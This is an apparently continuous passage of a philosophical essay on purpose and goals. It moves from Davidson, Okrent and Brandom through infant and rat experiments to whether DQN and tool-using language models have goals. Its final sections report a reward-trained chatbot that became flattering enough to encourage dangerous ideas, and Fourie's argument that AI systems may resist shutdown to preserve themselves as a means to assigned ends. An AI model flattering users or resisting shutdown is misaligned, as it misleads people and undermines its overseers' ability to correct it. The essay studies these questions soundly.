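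Davidson suggests how the idea of error might arise. Two creatures see a lion, and each hides behind a tree in view of the other. After this has happened a few times, one may hide on seeing the other hide, without seeing a lion. Then, in poor light, one reacts to a lion as it normally reacts to a gazelle. It can check its reaction against the other's. Davidson calls this arrangement triangulation. It also helps to settle what a belief is about. Light and nerve signals are among the causes of a belief about a lion, but the lion is the nearest cause that the two creatures share. He claims only that something like triangulation is necessary for thought. A person fully grasps the difference between appearance and reality when she can explain a mistake, for example by saying that she thought the mirage was an oasis.

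The octopus isn't as free of standards as Davidson's argument suggests. He mentions that it may miss a tasty reward because of its choice. If so, it has failed to get food, however anyone sorts the letters. Davidson can grant this and still deny that the octopus thinks it was wrong, but then he has to show that wanting food requires the ability to have that thought. A lion that finds the buffalo has moved will change her approach. Okrent counts this as correcting a mistake, and the lion may do so without any idea of truth.

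The claim that concepts depend on one another also does less to undermine the case for animal beliefs than it seems to. In *Intentionality*, Allen (2001) considers the objection that we cannot say what a dog believes when it chases a squirrel up a tree, because people know, for instance, that squirrels are related to rats, and dogs presumably don't. Allen answers that by carefully comparing what dogs and people can distinguish, we could describe the dog's belief at greater length and cancel whatever does not apply. Davidson could reply that this tells us what the dog can discriminate, not that it judges anything. Still, we should not deny that a dog has concepts merely because they would be strange to us.

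In a third essay, *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson explains why rationality matters for having thoughts at all. If a woman believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti, we would probably be wrong to interpret her as also believing that Tahiti is west of Honolulu. A belief's logical relations partly determine which belief it is, so a state without those relations would not be a belief. An astronomer also uses standards of reasoning, but does not have to find that black holes meet them, as an interpreter must with a person's beliefs.

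Some readers think Davidson's arguments show only that nobody could confirm that a speechless creature thinks. On that reading, language has only epistemic priority, and the dog might have thoughts that we can never verify. His remark about creatures that cannot recognise error is a stronger claim, though his arguments may not support it. He also doesn't fit Okrent's third step very well. He says that we have to understand rules and conventions through intentions and beliefs, so he isn't trying to explain reasons in terms of rules, and an objection to explaining them that way may not apply to him.

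### Why rules are not enough

Okrent's objection starts with a problem from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to count by twos writes 996, 998, 1,000 and then 1,004, and insists he is going on in the same way. The teacher can give him another rule for applying the first, but he can misapply that too. If acting for a reason always required acknowledging a rule, the pupil would need another rule for each application, without end. So people must sometimes act for reasons they have not made explicit to themselves.

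Brandom accepts this and uses the same regress to conclude that norms must be implicit in what people do before anyone can state them. Okrent asks how a norm could be implicit in behaviour and considers several answers.

Everybody behaving alike can't be enough to establish a norm. A bad parent is still subject to the norms for parents, which is why we call him a bad one, and some communities have ideals that hardly anybody lives up to.

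Sellars suggested that training might explain how people can act because of a rule they cannot yet state. A teacher who can state a rule can train children to say "blue" when they see blue things, and the children then speak as they do because of the teacher's rule. But at one time nobody could state any rule, so the first speakers had no such teachers.

Sellars and Brandom therefore appeal to how members of a group assess one another. An act is incorrect if the others treat it as incorrect, for example by punishing it, even if none of them can state the rule. Once the group has words for "if" and "then", its members can state the rules they have been enforcing and act on them explicitly. On Okrent's reading of Brandom, intentional states first appear at this point.

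Okrent agrees that social norms depend on what people accept and correct, and that speaking a language requires social norms. But assessment has to affect what people do, so he asks what reward and punishment could be in a group whose members have no beliefs or desires.

Brandom mentions two possible accounts of punishment without choosing between them. One is that punishment might be any response that makes the behaviour less frequent. Okrent objects that nobody could then break a rule, because whatever members of the group do afterwards results from how the others have responded to them, and so accords with whatever rule those responses established. The argument doesn't establish this, because a response can make an act less likely without preventing it, and the act would then still be the kind that the group discourages. A different case supports Okrent's objection to the definition better.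 Suppose a mother shouts at her son for taking food before his grandmother, and he enjoys the attention and does it more often. By this definition she has rewarded him, yet it seems obvious that she tried to punish him and failed.

The other possibility is that punishing somebody means changing his rights or obligations. But rights and obligations are norms, and assessment was supposed to explain where norms come from. Okrent compares this to an unredeemed bank draft.

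Okrent answers that reward and punishment involve ends in two ways. People who punish are trying to do something, and they succeed only if the other person gets something he wants to avoid. (For simpler creatures, he speaks of needs instead of wants.) The mother failed because she was mistaken about what her son wanted, but his grandmother still ought to have been served first.

The rest of the argument is that nobody can act on an explicit rule without belonging to a group with implicit norms. A group has such norms only if its members assess one another, and they can do this only if they act for ends. But Okrent thinks that wasps and lions act for ends without having any rules. Acting on a rule therefore depends on a simpler kind of action, acting for ends, which does not require rules.

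### Where a follower of Brandom could resist

Brandom could insist on explaining norms only by other norms. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he imagines a community where people may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a particular tree. The others might beat an offender with sticks or bar him from the weekly festival. Barring him changes what he is permitted to do, and if he turns up anyway, they can respond by changing something else he is permitted to do. Each norm would then be explained by other norms, without any need to mention what the offender wants.

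Okrent would say that this leaves the origin of norms unexplained. Brandom can answer that he is describing what norms are, not how they began. But the example also depends on what people care about. If nobody minded missing the festival or losing anything else to a ban, bans would not change what anybody did. The rules could still be written down, but it is hard to see how they could be implicit in the practice of such people.

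Laurier offers another defence in *Non-Conceptually Contentful Attitudes in Interpretation*, arguing that the attitudes on which Brandom bases norms are best seen as intentional but without conceptual content. The early assessors could then treat an act as incorrect before they had the concept of incorrectness. This would help with the mother and her son, since she could be aiming at something without being able to state it. But anyone who accepts this defence concedes a good deal to Okrent, because these attitudes would be directed at something before anyone spoke.

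Laurier thinks his proposal is compatible with Brandom's view that such intentionality is derivative. But the combination is circular as an answer to Okrent. Speakers would get their norms from earlier assessors, whose attitudes would be about something only because speakers later interpreted them that way.

Griffin (2018) would abandon the requirement of language. Brandom is an inferentialist, meaning he thinks the content of a thought or sentence depends on what it follows from and what follows from it. Griffin argues that an inferentialist has no good reason to reserve intentionality for language users, and that doing so commits Brandom to implausible claims. If an animal can draw a conclusion without putting it into words, the fifth step of the argument fails and the dog may have reasons.

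Davidson can avoid the difficulty most easily, because he treats belief, desire and meaning as equally basic and did not set out to explain how thought developed from something simpler. His lion example is still awkward for him, since the two creatures hide behind trees, presumably to avoid the lion. Even if triangulation requires only that they respond alike to the same things, it isn't clear why either would treat the other's response as a reason to check its own if nothing mattered to them.

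Okrent's argument shows at most that norms require agents to whom something matters, not that what matters to them must derive from the needs of a living body. For that further claim, Okrent relies on his separate theory that every system of goals depends on an organism's continuing life.

### Reason as a form of animal life

Okrent and his opponents disagree about whether people could have reasons without a more basic, animal kind of purpose. In *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2016), the philosopher Matthew Boyle objects to theories on which people perceive and desire as other animals do, with an ability to reflect added on top. He thinks these theories face a problem like Descartes's problem of connecting mind and body. If the woman's thirst only pushes her towards the kettle, it is unclear how it could count in favour of anything when she deliberates. It is also unclear what would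 make the thirsty animal and the reflecting thinker a single subject.

Boyle argues instead that reason changes what it is to perceive and to want. When the woman wants tea, the tea already seems to her worth having, and she can ask whether it really is. Her desire therefore differs from a dog's by more than an added judgement, so neither has to serve as the model for the other.

Michael Thompson, in *Life and Action* (2008), gives this position a theory of explanation. The statement that the mayfly breeds shortly before dying is true even though most mayflies die long before they breed, because it describes a form of life, not what usually happens. Thompson argues that we need the idea of a form of life even to describe what is going on in an organism. An amoeba reproduces by cell division, but when a cell in a person's skin divides, it helps maintain her body. The difference lies in the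 form of life to which each process belongs.

Thompson thinks action has a comparable structure. If we ask a man why he is breaking eggs, he may answer that he is making an omelette. He explains one action as part of a larger action he is already carrying out. Thompson thinks this is more basic than explaining the egg-breaking by a desire to make an omelette. Explanations of actions and of organisms both place a part within a whole that may never be completed, but he does not define either kind of explanation in terms of the other.

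Thompson's account of life could help Okrent, who defines a goal by referring to what organisms of a kind "typically" do. If "typically" describes a form of life, the turtle that the gull ate still had a goal, even if few turtles reach the sea. But he would not accept Okrent's attempt to base human reasons on animal goals.

The claim that reason transforms an animal's whole life seems too strong. A person's heart pumps blood much as a dog's does, and people pull their hands away from a hot kettle before thinking. Boyle can limit his claim to the perceptions and desires that people can consider when deciding what to do. He would then need to explain how these relate to the reflexes and appetites that people share with dogs, and a follower of Okrent would explain this by appealing to natural goals.

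### The toy and the promise

The dog is the hardest case for Brandom's account. Suppose the man ignores the toy, and the dog pushes it against his shoe and then carries it to somebody else. The dog does this even if no one is interpreting its behavior, and it stops when somebody throws the toy. Davidson can call this a more complicated version of what the fly does, but if he accepts that the dog is trying to get someone to play, he accepts that it has a purpose of its own, whether or not he calls its inner states thoughts.

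The dog isn't an easy case for Okrent either, since fetch does little to keep it alive. Play may prepare dogs for hunting or help them live together, but a dog that is fed by people and will never hunt still plays fetch. Okrent can say that the dog's flexible behaviour shows what it wants, and that only an animal with needs could have come to want anything. Natural goals would then be a condition for having wants, but not the source of what this dog wants. On Boyle's view, the dog wants a game in the way that dogs want things. This avoids treating it as a defective speaker, but leaves open what such wanting consists in.

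A promise tests the theories in the opposite direction. A woman has promised to drive her neighbour to the hospital. She is then offered well-paid work on the same day, and she could easily invent a believable excuse. She would prefer the money, but she drives him because she promised. Even if she wants to keep her promise more than she wants the money, she wants to keep it only because she thinks she ought to, as a Kantian would expect.

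Okrent discusses norms like this one in *Nature and Normativity*. According to Garson, Okrent holds that the norms of social roles are only indirectly connected with survival. Social animals have to fill their roles well for the group to survive, and even baboons respond to such norms. This may help explain why humans have the practice of promising. But it doesn't give the woman's reason for driving to the hospital, which is that she promised. Thompson's account is closer to what she would say herself. He holds that a practice can explain an individual act directly, so keeping this promise doesn't have to benefit her.

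None of this refutes Okrent's argument, which concerns what makes promising possible, not why anybody keeps a particular promise. If norms arise from the way people treat one another's acts, creatures with nothing to gain or lose could not make promises. Dogs could still want to play in a world without promises. So the ability to act on a rule depends on the ability to act for ends, but not the reverse. That conclusion rests on the social account of norms, which Okrent shares with Brandom but Davidson does not need. Boyle and Thompson could accept it too, since they agree that the woman is an animal. But they would deny that she has her reason for keeping the promise *in virtue of* an animal's goals, and Okrent's argument does not establish that she does.

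## Evidence from infants, children and animals

Woodfield thought that wanting something is the core case of having a goal, and that people extend the idea to other things by analogy. If he is right, we might expect children to understand what people want before they see purposes anywhere else. Psychologists have looked into this by showing moving shapes to infants and by asking older children about rocks and lions.

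These studies bear most directly on epistemic priority, because they concern how people come to recognise purposes. They bear less directly on conceptual priority. If infants understand goals at an age when they have no idea of desires, then it is possible to understand goals without understanding desires, provided that the infants' idea of a goal is the same as ours. But it wouldn't follow that the idea of a desire depends on the idea of a goal.

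The order in which people learn about the two kinds of purpose is not evidence of which kind is metaphysically prior. Ernest Nagel objected to Mayr that people judge whether a process has a goal without seeing any program inside the organism. *Goal attributions in biology* replies that the objection confuses how we can tell that something has a goal with what makes it true that it has one.

### A ball that jumps over nothing

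Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) studied how infants interpret an animation in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. A small circle moves towards a large one, stops at a rectangle between them, and goes back. Then it jumps over the rectangle and touches the large circle. The infants watched this until they began to lose interest, and the experimenters then took the rectangle away. In one test the small circle jumped as before, although there was nothing to jump over. In the other it went straight to the large circle.

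These infants looked longer at the old jump than at the new straight path, as if the jump surprised them, although infants usually look longer at something new. Other infants had first seen the same jump with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. They looked about equally long at both tests, so the first group probably didn't look longer at the jump just because infants like jumps. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reports the same pattern at 9 months but not at 6.

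Infants can also infer a goal that they never see reached. In another animation, a big ball chases a small one off the screen, taking a detour round a gap that is too narrow for it. The experimenters then showed 12-month-olds how the chase ended. According to Csibra, the infants looked longer if the small ball stopped and the big one went past it than if the big one stopped beside it. Wagner (2018), in *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, ran a version with 20 infants in the chasing condition and added controls in case infants simply find it more interesting when one ball passes another.

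Infants also show this sensitivity in their actions, which is useful evidence because looking times are hard to interpret. Fourteen-month-olds who watch an adult switch on a light by touching it with her head will usually copy her. In a version Csibra describes, the adult was holding a blanket round her shoulders with both hands, and only a minority of infants used their heads. The others apparently saw that she had used her head because her hands were busy, while their own hands were free.

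Infants seem to expect agents to act efficiently, but the effect is modest. *Teleological Stance*, a student thesis (Wik, 2021), combined the results of 15 papers on 1,020 infants aged 3 to 15 months. In the 36 conditions where infants had first seen an efficient action, they looked longer at the inefficient one afterwards, with a standardised difference of 0.43, which is usually considered small. In the 17 control conditions there was no reliable difference. The effect was largest at 12 to 14 months (0.83) and was not statistically significant at three and a half months (0.19). Small studies tended to report bigger effects, which suggests that some studies with weak results were never published, so 0.43 may be too high.

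*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) gives some reassurance about one-year-olds. It tested 24 infants aged 12 months and found that they looked longer when a character took an unnecessary detour. The data were about 324 times as probable if infants have this preference as if they don't (the Bayes factor).

### Whether infants think about minds

In 1995, Gergely and his colleagues thought that infants were taking Dennett's intentional stance and treating the circle as a rational agent. In *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, Premack and Premack (1997) objected that the infants had only attributed a goal to it. A creature that turns left when its target turns left need not *believe* that turning left will help, since it may adjust its movements automatically. They also thought that having a goal should not require rationality,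 because then nobody could pursue a goal irrationally.

Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, went on to propose that infants can interpret actions without attributing minds. Infants do this by taking a "teleological stance", which relates an action to an end state and to the obstacles in the way. The action has that end as its goal if it is the most sensible way to get there. The infant needs only her own view of where the barrier is and where the circle will end up, and doesn't have to suppose that the circle has any view of these things.

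Butterfill (2021), in *Goals and Targets*, shows why an observer can in principle identify the goal of an action without attributing mental states. When people plan, they start from a goal and look for a good way to bring it about. An observer can reason in the opposite direction, starting from what somebody does and looking for an outcome that this would be a good way to bring about. Neither the action nor the outcome is a mental state.

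Csibra and Gergely illustrate the difference with the joke about why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" gives only the end. "It wanted to be on the other side" refers to a desire the chicken had before crossing, which could have caused it to cross. But we judge the second answer in much the same way as the first, by asking whether crossing the road makes sense for a chicken that wants to be on the other side. They conclude that an explanation by desires contains a teleological one. We first find an end that makes sense of the action, and then attribute a representation of that end to the agent.

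On this view, children add desires and beliefs when real ends and obstacles no longer explain what people do. Suppose a woman goes to an empty cupboard for tea. The actual cupboard gives her no reason to go there, but a child can make sense of her action by imagining a cupboard with tea in it and supposing that the woman sees it that way. Csibra and Gergely compare this step to introducing imaginary numbers, which let mathematicians take square roots of negative numbers while keeping the rest of arithmetic.

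This reverses the order that Woodfield's account suggests, but the experiments don't establish it. Csibra and Gergely admit that they cannot show that infants attribute no desires. A defender of the intentional-first view can say that infants think "it wants to get there" and that talk of ends is short for this. Csibra and Gergely disagree, partly because infants pass the test with the circle well before they show any understanding of beliefs. They also predicted that autistic children, who have particular trouble with tests about other people's beliefs, would have no trouble with the circle, though nobody had tested this when they wrote.

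The argument from timing has become less secure. According to Cognition and Culture's *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?*, more than thirty studies report that children between 6 and 36 months old attribute false beliefs, but several attempts to replicate such results have failed. In one study, 16-month-olds apparently attributed false beliefs to a toy crane. Either infants aren't thinking about beliefs in these experiments, or they attribute beliefs much too freely. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* (2021) reports a positive result from an online study. When a rabbit had a false belief about where a toy was, infants spent about 57 per cent of their looking time on the rabbit that searched where it believed the toy to be, a small preference that was unlikely to be due to chance.

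Even if Csibra and Gergely are right, their result doesn't put organisms first. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999) reports that infants attributed a goal to a moving circle even without signs that it was alive or moved by itself. It concludes that infants' reasoning about goals is not limited to people, animals or agents. So the earliest idea of a goal seems to be neutral between minds and organisms, much as Wright's formula is. The circle has no goal, so the infants' judgement can't be evidence about which things really have goals.

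Jonas may also be partly right that we recognise purposes through our own experience. Three-month-olds cannot pick things up unless an experimenter gives them mittens that stick to toys. In a study Butterfill describes, only infants who had played with the mittens later showed that they could follow the goal of somebody else's reach. In another study, a dummy that held down the tongue made six-month-olds worse at following speech sounds that people make with the tongue, while one that held the lips did not.

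Such findings suggest that infants follow an action partly by using the system that controls their own movements. This would give a person's own activity a kind of epistemic priority. But reaching for a toy is a bodily activity that begins before a child can think about her own intentions, so this priority would support Jonas at least as well as it supports Woodfield.

### What rocks and lions are for

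Older children can say what they think things are for. In *The Scope of Teleological Thinking in Preschool Children* (1999), Deborah Kelemen asked American four- and five-year-olds and adults about living things, artefacts and natural objects. Both groups thought artefacts and body parts were for something. The children also gave purposes to whole animals and to things like clouds, which they might say were for raining. They could answer that a thing wasn't for anything, so the wording of the question doesn't fully explain their answers.

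In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (1999), Kelemen asked schoolchildren to choose among explanations for why rocks were pointy. One was that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time, and another was that the points kept animals from sitting on the rocks and smashing them. Younger children tended to prefer explanations like the second, and this preference lasted well into primary school.

Kelemen argues that children learn early that people act on intentions and make things for a purpose, and then explain rocks and clouds as if somebody had made those too. In a 2004 paper, she asked whether children are "intuitive theists". Csibra and Gergely agree that children could understand intentions early enough to use them in explaining artefacts and organisms, because two- and three-year-olds already explain actions by what people want. They deny that children first come to understand the goals of actions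 this way, since nine-month-olds already pass the test with the circle. Both theories can therefore be right. Infants might first understand goals without thinking about minds, then come to understand intentions, and later use intentions to explain rocks.

Frank Keil doubts that children trace every purpose to a maker. He asked them about the prickles on a rose and the barbs on barbed wire, which look alike and keep animals away in the same way. They tended to think the prickles were good for the rose, whereas the barbs were good for somebody else. This is close to the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic purpose, which children would have no reason to draw if they thought of the rose as just another artefact.

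Marissa Greif, Keil and their colleagues (2006) showed preschool children pictures of unfamiliar animals and artefacts and let them ask whatever they liked. The children often asked what the artefacts were for, but were more likely to ask what the animals ate or where they lived. So a child who says that lions are for going in the zoo when an adult asks may not think of lions that way unprompted. This is good evidence against the idea that children treat animals as tools, but the study didn't cover natural things that aren't alive, such as clouds.

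Religious teaching is unlikely to be the whole explanation for why children see purposes in nature. Adena Schachner, Kelemen and colleagues (2017) found that children in mainland China, a relatively secular country, also attributed purposes to natural objects more broadly than Chinese adults did. But a tendency shared across cultures need not involve a belief in a designer, even an implicit one. Bethany ojalehto, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin (2013) suggest that someone who says rain is for plants may be describing how rain and plants are related from the plants' point of view. On that reading, the answer might be reasonable.

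Kelemen's results therefore support only the claim that children readily explain things by purposes those things don't have. If her account of why they do so is right, intentions also have epistemic priority over purposes in *nature*. The results with the rose count against extending that conclusion to all of biology.

### Adults in a hurry

Education may suppress this tendency without removing it. Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston (2013) asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Scientists who had only about three seconds for each sentence accepted more of the mistaken explanations than those who could take their time. They still did well on control sentences, so they weren't just misreading everything.

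Tania Lombrozo, Kelemen and Deborah Zaitchik (2007) found a similar preference in patients with Alzheimer's disease. The patients were more likely than healthy older people to accept that rain exists so that plants and animals have water, and to prefer this to a physical explanation. The researchers took this as a sign that the childhood preference persists in adults, who normally suppress it using what they know about causes.

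Another explanation is that people who are rushed or have lost some of their knowledge rely on a rough test of whether a thing suits its supposed function. Oxygen is useful to animals, and rain to plants. Emily Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) found that people are more willing to accept an explanation by purpose when a thing's structure fits the supposed function well. Somebody who relies on this test needn't be thinking of a designer.

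These studies show that even experts see purposes where there are none, which Searle and Nissen might cite in support of their views. But people who are wrong to think that rain has a purpose could still be right that hearts have one, just as there are real faces even though people also see faces in clouds.

### When rats stop wanting sugar

Experiments on animals can address whether an animal itself represents the goal of its behavior. Premack and Premack mention a rat that has learned to swim through a flooded maze to food. When the maze is drained, the rat runs through it instead. Running uses different movements from swimming, so this was a problem for psychologists who thought the rat had learned only a series of movements. But the rat might have learned only where to go, without having the food in mind.

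Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised a more searching test in 1981, now known as outcome devaluation. It has four steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for one kind of food, such as sugar pellets. It also gets a second kind of food without having to do anything.
2. The experimenters take the lever away and make one of the foods unattractive by following it with an injection that makes the rat ill.
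3. They put the lever back, but pressing it no longer brings any food.
4. They count how often the rat presses.

When tested without any food, rats pressed the lever less if the experimenters had spoiled the sugar they used to work for than if they had spoiled the free food. The rats seem to have combined two things, that pressing brings sugar and that sugar is now unpleasant. If food had simply strengthened a connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, they would have had no reason to press less, since nothing bad had ever followed a press. They also couldn't have learned anything new about the result of pressing during the test, because no food arrived.

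More training can change this result. Adams (1982) compared rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500. Spoiling the food made the first group press less, but the second group went on pressing much as before. Psychologists call the second group's behaviour a habit. The food explains how these rats came to press the lever, but their current liking for the food no longer affects whether they press. Habits of this kind are harder to produce in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra training failed to turn people's actions into habits.

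In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Heyes and Dickinson argued that we should explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if the action depends both on what the animal knows about its consequences and on how much it values them. They discuss an experiment by Wayne Hershberger in which a bowl of food moved away from chicks twice as fast as they approached it, so they could reach it only by walking away from it. The chicks kept running towards it. If the bowl had been an ordinary one, a one-year-old child or a philosopher would have taken the chicks to be running to get the food.

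Under Wright's formula, the habitual rat still presses the lever for the sake of food, because it presses as a result of the food that pressing used to bring. Its pressing no longer has a purpose under Ducasse's definition, even though its paw makes the same movement. Experimenters can use devaluation to find out which rat represents an end, but not whether having a purpose requires representing one.

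The experiments make it harder to maintain that only speakers represent ends. Davidson could say that the rat has no concept of sugar and cannot think that it might be mistaken about sugar. But the rat's behaviour depends on an absent outcome and on whether the rat still wants it, and that is much of what we mean when we say that the woman fills the kettle because she wants tea.

In Balleine and Dickinson (1991), rats that had been ill once after eating a food kept pressing a lever for it until they tasted it again. Apparently, they had not learned from the illness alone that they no longer liked the food, and had to eat some to find out. An organism-first philosopher can point out that the rat learns what to want from how its body reacts. That would explain where this desire came from, but it wouldn't show that every desire must come from a living body's needs.

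## Whether an AI system can have goals of its own

A rat learns to press a lever when pressing it brings sugar. Engineers train some computer programs similarly, by rewarding what the programs do, and call these programs agents. Calling a program an agent doesn't settle whether it has goals of its own or only the goals of the people who made it. Philosophers developed most theories of purpose with people and other living things in mind, but we can see what the theories imply about machines by applying each one to the same three cases.

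Two cases are the bacterium that swims towards sugar and DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. DQN receives the picture on the screen, chooses joystick movements, and gets the points it scores as a reward. Engineers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which they adjust a system by rewarding its outputs.

The remaining case is a language model that acts through tools. A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Engineers can connect it to software that carries out some of what it writes, such as a command to open a file, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. If somebody asks the model to find out why a program keeps crashing, it might open some files, change a line, and run the program again to see whether the change worked.

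| View | Bacterium swimming to sugar | DQN playing for points | Language model mending a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ducasse: a purpose requires a belief and a desire | No. It has no beliefs about how to get sugar. | Probably not. It estimates what a move will score, but nothing in it is clearly a desire. | Perhaps. It can put the end and the means into words, and the words may guide what it does. |
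| Searle: purposes depend on minds, and minds on consciousness | No. Observers supply the purpose. | No. Observers and makers supply the purpose. | Only if it is conscious. |
| Brandom: acting for a reason requires acknowledging norms in language | No. It has no language. | No. It has no language. | Perhaps. It can state reasons, but it may be impossible to hold it to them. |
| Okrent: goals depend on the life of a kind of organism | Yes. Bacteria of its kind live by feeding in this way. | No. It is not alive. | No. It is not alive. |
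| Organisational account: goals belong to systems that maintain themselves | Yes. Its swimming feeds the body that swims. | No. Its play does nothing to build or repair it. | No. People build and repair the computers it runs on. |
| Selected-effect account: purposes come from a history of useful effects | Yes. Such swimming fed its ancestors. | Yes, if learning counts as selection. Training kept the moves that led to points. | It depends on the training. Rewards for finished tasks may give it a goal. |
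| Wright: a system does something because doing it tends to bring about the end | Yes. It swims this way because doing so tends to lead to food. | Yes. It makes its moves because they tend to lead to points. | Probably. It runs tests because tests tend to lead to working programs. |
| Dennett: a system has goals if the intentional stance predicts it well | Yes, in a limited way. | Yes, within the game. | Yes. The stance predicts much of what it does in detail. |

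Okrent and the defenders of the organisational account have the clearest reasons for including the bacterium, and the same reasons exclude both machines. Ducasse and Brandom exclude the bacterium but might accept the language model.

### How learning could give a machine goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that DQN has a goal because of how it learned to play. He starts from Dretske's theory of action. Under this theory, a bird's peck at a red pellet is an action if three conditions hold: some internal state of the bird varies with whether red pellets are in view, the bird learned to peck when it is in that state, and it learned this partly because the state goes with red pellets.

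Butlin thinks these conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, was trained by supervised learning. For each picture, it gave every category a probability, and the training procedure then adjusted its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, to make the correct label more likely next time. Some pattern of activity inside AlexNet came to produce the answer "panda" because that pattern occurs with pictures of pandas, so AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions. But although AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, it isn't pursuing anything.

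DQN learned without anyone telling it the correct move. It found out only how its score had changed, and each move affected what it saw next. A move that scores nothing may therefore be worth making because of where it leads. To take account of this, DQN keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future score it can expect if it makes move *a* in situation *s*. After each move, it adjusts this estimate in the direction of

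R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward DQN has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best move in the new situation. The number γ, usually a little below 1, makes later points count for less. Suppose DQN had valued a move at 2, the move scores nothing, and DQN values the best next move at 10. If γ is 0.9, the result is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so DQN raises its estimate for the move. The next time DQN reaches this situation, the higher estimate will raise the value of whatever move led there, so credit for points passes back to the moves that made them possible.

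DQN thus learns to make some moves *because* of what they lead to. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. In his view, something is an agent if and only if some of its outputs result from learning that has this sensitivity. AlexNet could not have learned in this way, since its answer to one picture has no effect on the next picture. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best isn't generally an agent either, because its choices don't change its situation. Nor is a program that plans a route on a map its programmers supplied, because it hasn't learned anything.

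This also explains why DQN has a goal while AlexNet has only a function. Learning preserves weights for their effects, much as natural selection preserves traits, so parts of both programs have functions. But when we explain DQN's moves by the points they lead to over a whole game, we explain the behaviour of the whole program. Because the system that learned is the same one that acts, Butlin avoids the objection that a history of selection gives purposes only to a lineage.

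On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends heavily on its history. Suppose engineers record DQN's moves and use supervised learning to train a second program to copy them. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, even if it plays exactly as DQN does, because its own training took no account of the moves' consequences. DQN, however, remains an agent even after the engineers stop its learning. Butlin also accepts Millikan's verdict on Swampman, and anyone who doubts that verdict will doubt these claims too.

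The goal Butlin attributes to DQN is modest. He is not trying to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or how an animal's goal-directed behaviour differs from habit. If the programmers made points worthless, DQN would play on as before until it had learned new estimates, like the overtrained rats that kept pressing for spoiled food. Butlin contrasts DQN with R-Max, a method by which a program stores where each action leads and how much reward each situation brings, and compares sequences of actions before choosing one. If we changed the stored reward for one situation, the program could change its behaviour at once. An R-Max program comes closer than DQN to having a represented end, though Butlin counts both as agents.

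### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of texts. Its guesses don't change the texts, so it cannot learn to choose a word for its consequences. Butlin concluded in 2022 that a model with only this training is not an agent. He thought it might learn to anticipate how a sentence was likely to end, but that doing so only to predict the next word better would not be acting for a goal. Using a different test, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) also concluded in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* that the best language models of the time were not yet agents.

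The conclusion is different for language models trained by reinforcement learning. Butlin mentioned that one such model, InstructGPT, had learned from people's ratings of its answers. Each word of an answer becomes part of what the model reads next, and the rating applies to the whole answer, so the model can learn to choose early words for what they make possible later. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides, reports that Butlin has since accepted chatbots with this training as agents, with the reservation that they learn from single replies rather than whole conversations.

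Developers now also reward language models for completing tasks that take many steps. A model may open a file, run a test and read the result, but get a reward only if the program works at the end. If the reward makes every step on the way more likely, the model comes to open files because of what this leads to. Butlin had already allowed for this kind of learning when he counted programs as agents even if they record only the total reward after each action, not the steps in between. A language model that learned to use tools in this way is therefore an agent by his criterion.

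It may be unclear how much of the model's behaviour comes from this training. The texts it first learned from include many records of programmers opening files and running tests, and a model might do the same by continuing such a record. It would then be like the program that copied DQN. Butlin says that systems become agents gradually, as learning from reward explains more of what they do. So two models might both run a test before handing in their work, one mainly because it has learned to test as a means to a working program, and the other mainly because it is imitating programmers.

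Rewards can also produce aims that nobody chose. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, describes a version of ChatGPT that was rewarded for positive responses and became so flattering that it encouraged users in dangerous ideas. The paper concludes that AI agents already have "goals of their own". This is true in the sense that the goals may not be the ones their makers intended, but an unintended purpose isn't necessarily an intrinsic one. If people start using a church's steps as a meeting place, the steps gain a purpose the builders never intended, but that purpose still comes from people.

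### Ends imposed like those of a bed

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) argues that AI systems have only extrinsic purposes. Fourie thinks people impose ends on AI systems when they design, train and use them, just as they impose on the wood of Aristotle's bed the end of being good to sleep on. Silicon conducts electricity by nature, but it has no natural tendency to serve customers or win games.

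Nobody asks a machine to resist being switched off, but Fourie explains such behaviour by what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, meaning what must be true for an end to be achieved. A house, for example, requires bricks and beams, and finishing a long task usually requires a system to stay running and get what it needs. A machine could therefore act to preserve itself because of an end that people gave it, even if its own existence did not matter to it. Fourie infers that we should expect such tendencies and manage them, not treat them as faults that engineers can remove.

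The account of hypothetical necessity is convincing, so self-preserving behaviour is poor evidence of an intrinsic purpose. The comparison with the bed is weaker. A bed does nothing to become easier to sleep on, whereas DQN found moves that its makers may never have thought of. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems have beliefs and desires. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, they deny that a marionette has them because each of its movements depends on the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about that particular movement. DQN's makers decided that it should score points but didn't choose its moves.

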